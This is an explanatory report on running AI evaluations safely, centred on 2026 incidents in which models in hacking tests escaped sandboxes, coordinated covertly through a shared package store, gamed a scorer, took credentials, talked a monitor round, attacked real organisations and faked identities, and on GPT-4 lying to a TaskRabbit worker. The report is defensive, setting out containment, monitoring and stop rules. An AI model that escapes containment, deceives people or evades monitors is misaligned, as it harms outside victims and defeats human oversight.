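A test can do damage while it runs. Hacking tests carry the most risk, because the evaluator tells a model to break into something, gives it the tools to do so, and usually switches off the filters that would block such work for ordinary customers. The sandbox is then often the only thing keeping the attack away from real systems.

Between 20 and 28 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each discovered that models in hacking tests had attacked real organisations or people. All three published detailed accounts that show fairly clearly which precautions failed.

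### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The agents needed to install software, so they could reach a package store that OpenAI hosted on its own network, and the store could reach the internet to fetch packages. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but agents used the shared store to leave each other messages and then to escape their sandboxes.

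The first signs came weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report (OpenAI, 2026), the store was first used successfully to reach the internet on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

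On 4 July, the agents overloaded the store, and it crashed. Staff then found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the store offline, withdrew the agents' login details, blocked the route the agents had used and built a new store. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The people leading this response did not know about the message board or what it meant.

By the next day, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI's security tools raised another alert on 19 July, and a day later its staff found evidence that the attack had come from their own evaluation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July.

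Greenblatt and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. These figures are approximate because AI agents did much of the reading and some activity is missing from the data.

According to the investigation, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. It did not, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part, writing that the attack was unethical or outside their task.

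### One open connection at an outside tester

Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped them all on 23 July, the first day of the review. It found four incidents, including one from January 2026 that its first search of 141,006 runs had missed. All four happened in tests built by the security firm Irregular. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew that the connection was open.

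Claude Opus 4.7's attack did the most damage. The model attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5's malicious software was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the company was real.

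The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the model tried to abandon its task when it could no longer reach its target, and tried seven more times later in the run. Every attempt failed, and the model broke into other people's systems.

The same environment caused trouble for other developers. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website after mistaking it for the fictional target. Meta confirmed a similar case in a statement to Reuters, reported in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Much of the trouble at the three developers came from one mistake at one supplier, though the press reports make the failures look separate.

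Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario. That is consistent with the attacks on the company that was targeted because of its name. But Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the open connection must have affected more than one.

### The British test with internet access

AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

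AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close and that an alert person, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it. The institute learned of the activity only because its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour, by which time the agents had been active for up to three days.

### What the cases had in common

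| Cause | OpenAI | Anthropic, in Irregular's tests | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeated isolation | Yes, through unknown flaws in a shared service | No, the way out was open | No, agents did not try to break out of the sandbox |
| Misconfiguration | Not the main route out | Yes, internet access left on by mistake | Yes, some prompts made the task seem impossible within its limits |
| Permitted access | Software packages, through the shared store | None intended | Open internet |
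| Unsolvable tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Targets that the model could not reach or struggled to reach in three of the four incidents | Very hard tasks, made harder by the faulty prompts |
| Unclear scope | Some agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and continued | No prompt set limits on where to look | Networks listed, but no rules for using the internet |
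| No live monitoring | Monitors of the models' reasoning did not cover these tests | Mostly automated checks of a sample of transcripts afterwards | General security monitoring only |

Agents broke through a working barrier only in OpenAI's case, so a stronger sandbox alone would not have fixed the problem in the other two. All three cases involved tasks that agents could not solve, or believed they could not, and none had purpose-built live monitoring. Evaluators can work on both problems without waiting for a better sandbox.

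### Justifying each connection

The safest default is no connection at all. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out what the company now requires of outside organisations that run hacking tests on its unreleased models. The test environment may connect only to the model itself, and the keys for that connection have to stay outside the environment. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. AISI likewise now expects staff to justify internet access each time. (Whether realism is a good enough justification is a separate question.)

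AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, but admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A justification for accepting a risk therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a review whenever a more capable model arrives.

OpenAI's sandboxes could not reach the internet directly, but the package store could. The evaluator therefore has to check what each service available to the sandbox can itself reach, and whether agents can leave anything there for other agents to find. If the evaluator knows in advance which packages the task requires, installing them before the run avoids both problems.

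### Verifying isolation before the run

Anthropic and Irregular both believed that internet access was off, but a single attempt to connect from inside the environment would have shown that it was on. Anthropic now requires testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, because settings change from one to the next.

A small trial run is a poor substitute for this check. The open connection was present in every simulation, but Irregular reports that the harmful behaviour occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a trial of 100 runs would have had at most about a 1% chance of showing the behaviour.

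Next, Anthropic wants the tester to use the model to check the sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, internet access stays off, and ideally this all happens inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends checking the sandbox at length because a hacking test may run thousands of times, and each run gives the model another chance to find a flaw.

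A model that fails to escape during a test may still be able to, because this result, like any other capability result, is only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the summer, and its models still found flaws that nobody knew about. The company now runs high-risk code inside virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), with one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster of computers.

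If two barriers each fail one time in a hundred and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in ten thousand. Independence is hard to ensure when agents can collect passwords. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained login details for the company's own security-monitoring tool, so one breach could have helped them defeat another safeguard. An agent that gets past one barrier should not be able to reach the credentials for the other.

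### Stating the scope

Anthropic's rules require every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. The limits must be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access", because a claim could be wrong. A model that is told it has no connection and then reaches a real website has some reason to think the website is fake. An instruction to stay off the internet still applies if the model turns out to have access.

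AISI's prompt was more careful than this in some ways. According to OpenAI (2026), it identified the networks that agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. But it gave no rules for the internet connection. AISI had assumed that a model with alignment training would not need them.

Fictional names need checking as well. Irregular did a background check when it invented its target company, but missed a little-known real domain. It now plans to repeat such checks before each run because people keep registering new domains.

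A clear scope helps, but it is not enough to keep an agent contained. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction in the opening prompt would have had plenty of time to lose its effect. At OpenAI, one agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

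### Checking that tasks have a solution

The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with no legitimate way to succeed has more reason to look for an illegitimate one. Anthropic therefore requires testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that agents can solve its tasks by the intended route.

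Removing impossible tasks is difficult. ExploitGym warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, because it can take great effort to find out whether a flaw is exploitable. Deleting every unsolved task would also remove the very hard ones that an evaluator needs.

A practical compromise is to let the agent report that the task seems broken and end the run, so that a person could look at the task later. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to do this eight times. OpenAI is now changing its training to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

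OpenAI found that the more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to join the message board. An evaluator who raises the token budget to draw out more of a model's ability should therefore expect more attempts to get around the limits, and tighten monitoring accordingly.

In some of AISI's runs, the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to finish the task properly, so making the tasks solvable would not have prevented every case.

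### Watching the run live

A live monitor reads the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic as they happen. Anthropic built one that looks for attempts to break out and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

Ordinary security software is badly suited to containing a system during a hacking test. Irregular points out that the logs of such a test are full of attacks, nearly all of them legitimate parts of the exercise. When Anthropic tried the filters from its released models on three of its incidents, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The filters would have stopped the whole test along with the attacks.

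The monitor needs a list of the addresses the agent is allowed to attack, so that it can judge who the agent is attacking instead of whether it is attacking. A fixed rule can handle part of this by ending the run if the agent connects to any address not on the list. An agent can't get past such a rule by persuasion, which is how Mythos 5 got past one of Anthropic's AI monitors.

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published its malicious software at around its 1,400th. A rule that ended the run at the first unexpected connection would have stopped the model long before anyone outside was at risk.

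OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly reports that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic also reports that its live monitor reliably catches the behaviour in its incidents. However, both companies had already studied these incidents when they ran the tests, so the monitors will probably do worse on a new kind of escape.

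### Setting stop rules

OpenAI's mistake on 27 June was to let a run continue after people had investigated an alert and found its cause. More monitoring would not have fixed this, because the alert worked. Without a rule for when to stop a run, someone on call has to weigh a vague worry against the certainty of interrupting colleagues' work.

OpenAI has since reversed the default. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged can end the run, and the company expects them to pause it if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown for when nobody answers, and on tools that can halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once.

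An hour is still slow compared with how quickly agents act. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents first extracted confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers, and 26 minutes later they had posted working login details for other agents to use. Anthropic's approach of blocking first and asking a person afterwards is much safer for anything that touches an outside system. It will interrupt some harmless runs, but the evaluator can repeat those.

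Before restarting tests after a breach, an evaluator should be able to explain the agents' behaviour as well as the flaw they exploited, and should repeat the isolation checks with the same model. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after it discovered the break-in at the package store. It had closed the route the agents had used but had not established why they were looking for one, and they found another within a day.

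Containment includes cleaning up what agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's revised incident plan will specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### Telling those affected

Victims may not notice an intrusion, so evaluators have to search their own records. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report, the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found the January incident about seven months after it happened. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations as well.

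The organisations acted fairly quickly once they knew about the incidents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations and Irregular on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. AISI told GitHub, where the fake identities had appeared, before publishing on 4 August. It also worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had approached.

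Other developers who use the same test environment need to know too. Irregular's warning reached OpenAI two days after Anthropic alerted Irregular. That is fast for a company in the middle of an investigation, but slow if other developers are still running the environment. Irregular wants the industry to agree in advance how to share evidence such as transcripts, so nobody has to negotiate this during an emergency.

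### Holding outside testers to the same standard

Anthropic had spent the spring of 2026 strengthening its security, and had moved about 150 product engineers onto that and related work. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside partners. The models it sent to Irregular had fewer safeguards than the ones it sold and ran in an environment that Anthropic had not checked well enough.

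The August requirements are meant to close this gap. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to the requirements, which it also follows in-house. It had paused outside hacking tests of those models after the incidents, and resumed them with the new rules in place.

The rules have two weaknesses. First, they rely on the tester's commitment, without inspection by Anthropic, even though the original problem was that two companies understood a setting differently. Second, they apply in full only to hacking tests, but models also try to leave their sandboxes during ordinary work, as they did in coding and data tasks that Anthropic re-created. One of the earliest attempts in OpenAI's records came from an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open the linked files. OpenAI's new monitoring requirement is broader,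 covering all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

Irregular plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with the customer, is reviewing more of the models' actions by hand, and is setting up an internal team to challenge its beliefs about containment. It is also preparing a white paper on running hacking tests securely. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers, and would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices.

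The short testing schedule may be the hardest thing to change. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. Checking every connection, confirming that every task works and letting the model attack its own sandbox would take much of that time. If a developer imposes these requirements without extending the deadline, the checks are likely to be skipped.

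Responsibility also stays with the developer, whatever the contract with the tester. Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration for its incident, but the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta with questions about its own containment and monitoring, and about how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. This scrutiny seems right, because the developer decides to hand over a model without its usual protections. Anthropic took the same view in July, when it said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

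### The dispute over the cause

In its first report, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had read that they had no internet access, so they could reasonably assume that what they found was a simulation. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real.

By 31 August, the company blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems. These were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In its later assessment, the company also withdrew the basis for the July judgement, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The encouraging example also held up poorly, because when Anthropic replayed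 the moment at which its research model had backed off, the same model did so only about 5.5% of the time.

Irregular still thinks its main incident reveals little about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. This is a good argument about ability, but it doesn't explain why a model would attack a website outside the simulated network when its instructions gave the addresses inside that network where it would find its target.

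The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to advertise the models' power. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible and put its largest planned training run on hold.

The evidence suggests that both the model and its set-up affect whether it stays in scope. Anthropic is probably right that its incidents would not have happened in a sealed environment. But in AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of scope far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same environment. Although the runs influenced each other, which weakens the comparison, the set-up is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The set-up still matters a great deal. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its public products.

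Different people have to address the two causes. Developers have to train models to stop when a task leads them somewhere they should not go. Evaluators can't assume that this training has worked, since finding out is often the purpose of the test. AISI concludes that containment should never depend on the model choosing to stay inside.

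## Protecting people, hazardous information and access to the model

A sandbox keeps a model away from outside computers, but it can't protect the people who take part in a test. Evaluators pay workers to rate answers, hire experts to question models about weapons, and recruit volunteers to attempt tasks with a model's help. They also hold information and login details that someone could use to cause harm.

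### People who never agreed to take part

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether the model could get a person to help it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Vice reports that the worker asked, half-joking, whether they were talking to a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal what it was and replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer.

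The worker probably lost no more than a few minutes, but they had asked a fair question and been lied to, in an experiment they didn't know about. Shevlane and colleagues mention this case when they warn that evaluations can do harm while they run, for example by distressing online workers. ARC could have hired someone who had agreed to join a study knowing that some details would be false. That person might have been more suspicious than an ordinary worker, which would have made the test a little less realistic.

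A 2025 experiment by University of Zurich researchers involved far more people. It tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months, according to The Decoder, the researchers' bots posted 1,783 comments without the users' knowledge. The most successful version tailored its arguments to the person it was answering and had a success rate of 18%. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

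In their prompt, the researchers also falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent, so the model should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns", according to The Decoder. Testers often have good reasons to get around a model's refusals, but a refusal here might have protected those users. Ethics reviewers should read the prompts for such a study as well as the research plan.

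The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university's ethics commission judged the risks minimal but gave the project's leader a formal warning, which came too late to protect anyone. The forum's moderators asked the university to block publication, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), and the researchers dropped the study after the backlash.

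Persuasion is worth testing because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in the EU's code. As the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum. A copy can't show whether a model's argument would have changed the mind of the person who wrote a post. Volunteers who know about the study can provide some of that evidence by stating their opinion before and after reading the model's argument.

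### Consent, debriefing and ethics review

Medicine and psychology have long-established rules for research on people. One requires consent, which means that people agree to take part after learning what they will do, what could go wrong, and that they can leave. Researchers studying deception can't reveal everything beforehand, so they ask people to accept that some details may be missing or false. Afterwards, they debrief participants by explaining what was really going on. Debriefing is especially important in a persuasion test, because participants may otherwise keep believing something false.

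In an ethics review, a committee with no stake in the results examines the plan before recruitment starts. It can ask whether any deception is necessary, whether a safer design would answer the research question, and who will look after participants who become upset.

Even professional testers, who know what the work involves, can find it disturbing. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested a chatbot that described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and pointed out a weakness in a major transit system where someone could release it. It also gave steps he had not asked for. He told the New York Times that he found its cunning "chilling", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). He also thought the safeguards the company added after his tests were insufficient.

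Employers can reduce the strain on testers by describing the material in advance and letting them stop without losing pay. Testers who have promised secrecy can't talk to friends about what they have read, so they need a colleague or counsellor who is allowed to hear it. Testers also need to know who will act on their findings.

### A laboratory trial with a harmless virus

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so uplift studies use a harmless task that requires many of the same skills.

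*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

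Participants had five tasks: measuring tiny amounts of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core of the trial because together they model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a common laboratory type that is not known to cause disease, and it carried a gene that makes cells glow green. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

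An ethics board approved the plan and every later change to it. Participants gave written consent, completed safety training and received hourly pay. Those who left would still be paid for the time they had worked. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results before authorising publication. Two funders each had a seat on the advisory board, and one of them was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

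Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the other results favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, which just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from moderately reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

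Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial had little power to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, which were much too high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey taken before the results were known. The 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists surveyed forecast rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, which were also much too high.

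### What the substitution does to the conclusion

Besides using a harmless virus, Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and DNA, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Someone who completed every task would still have been a long way from making a dangerous virus alone. The low success rates in both groups are therefore somewhat reassuring, since people who fail at the easier version would probably fail at the real one.

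The trial is weaker evidence about how much AI helps. It left out planning a whole project and obtaining materials, steps where written advice may be most useful. Participants also weren't allowed to study at home, while a real attacker could study all day and take more than eight weeks. These limits could make the measured benefit smaller than the real one.

Tests on a computer avoid the physical danger and show a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. These tasks don't test the manual skill that laboratory work requires, so the two studies are compatible.

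Novices also get less from the models than the models can provide. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 laboratory troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22% on the parts they answered, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models alone scored 55% to 61%.

The laboratory result is also out of date. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American think tank, published a reanalysis of the DNA assembly task, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 went on to make the right product, which suggested that a lack of manual skill had stopped the rest. The participants' notebooks showed that many had asked for several DNA fragments and then used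 the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, and the models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger benefit.

Repeating the trial would be slow. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The researcher suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do. This would suit models whose safeguards the developer can tighten later, but not models whose weights anyone can download. Trials with teams of experts would be harder still, because researchers would have to define success at something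 new and supervise more dangerous work.

### Four kinds of hazardous information

A test can also reveal dangerous information. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information reaches people who could do harm with it. Shevlane and colleagues name four kinds of material that evaluators should be careful with. They mostly ask only for caution, so the protections in the table, and their drawbacks, are drawn from wider practice.

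| Material | How it could do harm | Protection | What the protection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | They may show that a new kind of attack works | Publish the conclusion without the method | Outsiders can't check the finding |
| Test datasets | Someone could train a model on the dangerous questions and answers | Withhold the worst items, or ask proxy questions about harmless subjects | A proxy may track the dangerous ability poorly |
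| Elicitation techniques | Someone could use them to draw the same abilities out of similar models | Share them only with evaluators who need them | Other evaluators may underestimate their models |
| Trained models | A thief would get the dangerous ability ready-made | Store them securely and delete them after the test | Nobody can rerun the test later |

An evaluation result can be hazardous even if it includes no instructions. Shevlane and colleagues cite the observation that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. In most cases, though, an evaluator can give the warning and leave out the details. According to LiFO's *Τα AI chatbots μπορούν να περιγράψουν πώς φτιάχνονται βιολογικά όπλα*, Relman asked reporters not to name the pathogen, and readers could still understand his concern.

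A proxy question tests a skill on a safe subject. For example, the evaluator asks why a culture of a harmless virus has failed, instead of asking about a dangerous virus whose culture fails for the same reason. The evaluator has to show that models which answer the proxy questions well would also do well on the dangerous ones. A small secret set of dangerous questions can help establish this.

Disclosing a widely known prompting trick tells an attacker nothing new, but Shevlane and colleagues want more caution when an elicitation technique took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. Similarly, they worry less about retraining an existing model with a standard recipe than about work so original that a scientific conference might accept it, which they compare to experiments that make a virus more dangerous to study it. Evaluators sometimes train such models anyway, as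 OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to learn what an attacker could achieve.

Sharing results between companies is also risky, because a company that learns a rival's next model is far ahead may cut its own safety testing to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell each other promptly about serious alignment problems, but for dangerous abilities report only which thresholds a model has crossed and wait until release to share more detail.

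### How tests leak into training data

Publishing a test can also lead to contamination, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text. That text may include the test itself, a copy on a code-sharing site or a blog post explaining the answers.

Some test makers add a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, to every file in a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. Outsiders can ask a model to complete the string, and a model that succeeds has almost certainly been trained on a marked file. Failure proves little, because the model may have been trained on a copy without the string or may not have memorised the string. The method also relies on developers to filter their data.

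Private questions are a more direct check. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 public questions and 60% on 200 new questions of the same kind. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But the new questions might just be harder. The evaluator can check this by giving both sets to people, or to an older model whose training ended before the public set appeared.

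Keeping questions private takes continuous work. When an evaluator tests a model over the internet, the questions pass through the developer's computers, so the evaluator needs an agreement that the developer will not store them or train on them. Published transcripts can also reveal questions. Evaluators can regularly replace part of a private set and publish the retired questions, which lets outsiders check them for mistakes. For dangerous subjects, even the retired questions may have to stay secret.

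### Training a model to pass

A developer can also deliberately train a model on a test. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars cut their emissions during official tests but not on the road. A model trained on a safety test may behave well in the situations the test covers and badly in others, so its score is no longer good evidence of how it behaves outside the test.

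Using a test to select models can weaken the test even if nobody trains on it. Suppose that, out of 100 possible versions of a model, 50 are safe, 40 have a fault that the test detects and 10 have a fault that it misses. A developer who rejects every version that fails has 60 left, of which 10 are faulty. The test has cut the share of faulty versions from 50% to 17%, but it misses all the faults that remain, so running it again provides no further reassurance. Shevlane and colleagues fear that, over many generations of models, this kind of selection could favour training methods that produce deceptive models.

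Training a model on failures that a test has exposed can bring more than superficial improvement, as OpenAI's experience with tests built from past problems showed. But the developer needs evidence from outside the tests it trained on to find out whether an improvement carries over to actual use. It makes sense for an outside organisation to hold at least one set of safety tests that nobody uses to train models or choose between them.

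### Evaluators as targets

Outside evaluators often have access to unreleased models, or to models without their usual safeguards. These evaluators are usually much smaller than the developers whose models they test, and may be easier to break into.

METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of this kind in August. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer behind a login page. The researcher had built the app largely with AI, and a flaw in it silently turned the login off. An attacker found the site, asked an agent for its API key (the code that lets software use a developer's models) and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the models' developer had given METR for free.

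METR was used to heavy traffic and strange error messages from its own large evaluations, so the theft did not stand out. METR also received no bill that would have revealed it, and could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. The theft affected only public models because METR keeps sensitive access separate and this researcher did not have it. A key to an unreleased model on the same computer would have made the incident far more serious.

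In May, attackers who may have been after frontier models began to probe METR's public systems. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried passwords stolen elsewhere and sent deceptive messages to staff. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to read unpublished evaluation data. The database behind the viewer was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had put data from sensitive models into it by mistake. The attackers tried the viewer in passing, and METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent security researcher found it and received a reward from METR.

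Separating sensitive data from the rest worked in March but would have failed in May if the attackers had found the bug, because the data was in the wrong place. METR has since moved its public services to an isolated system, hired a head of security, made its login details expire sooner and added alerts for unusual spending where it can.

### Which access creates which risk

The risk depends on what the evaluator can do with the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates eight kinds of access against eight kinds of risk. The report comes from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and draws on discussions with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The table below lists only the risks the report rates as high.

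| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| The model's answers to prompts | Getting around its safeguards |
| The model's internals, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| The model's internals, to change | Tampering; getting around safeguards; harmful use; access that continues after the test |
| Settings, such as system prompts | None |
| Training data | Rebuilding the model's abilities elsewhere; accidental exposure |
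| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and outside connections | Access that continues after the test |
| The computers that run the model | Stolen login details; access that continues after the test |

A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is likely or would do great damage. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some are debatable. For instance, they treat stolen login details as not applicable to tools and outside connections, but elsewhere they list login tokens in that category.

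METR's experience fits the matrix's ratings fairly well. The matrix rates stolen login details as a medium risk when the user can only send prompts, and accidental exposure of test data as a high risk. Such an exposure nearly happened in May.

How quickly a developer can withdraw access also matters. A developer can cancel a stolen key within minutes of noticing the theft. But when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not get it back. Evaluators who need a model's internals should therefore work in a protected environment that doesn't allow copying, which is one of the controls Hurel and colleagues recommend. They also recommend login details that expire automatically, access limited to what the test requires, and a security check of the evaluator before access starts.

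They assign each of these controls to the developer alone or to the developer and evaluator jointly. The March theft shows why joint responsibility is difficult. METR's developer partner could not see a researcher's personal cloud computer, and METR could not set a spending limit on the developer's key. A contract should name who handles each control.

The matrix covers only human attackers. A model under test may also collect login details and use them, as OpenAI's agents did in July. METR's attacker needed only to ask an agent for its key, so evaluators should keep keys where agents can't read them.

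## Choosing when the three properties conflict

An evaluator will lack the time, money or permission to follow all of the advice so far. Some of the advice also conflicts. For example, cutting off the internet makes a hacking test safer but less like a real attack, and publishing the tasks lets outsiders find mistakes but lets developers train on the answers.

Suppose a developer hires a four-person firm to test an unreleased model's hacking ability. The firm has three weeks and a $20,000 budget for running models, which doesn't include salaries. The developer wants to know whether to release the model to everyone or, at first, only to vetted security teams.

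### Starting from the result that would change the decision

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice that the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) has published for evaluators with limited resources. INESIA recommends that they first settle what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. It also advises them to begin with light tests that show where to look more closely, and to state the limits of their work in the report.

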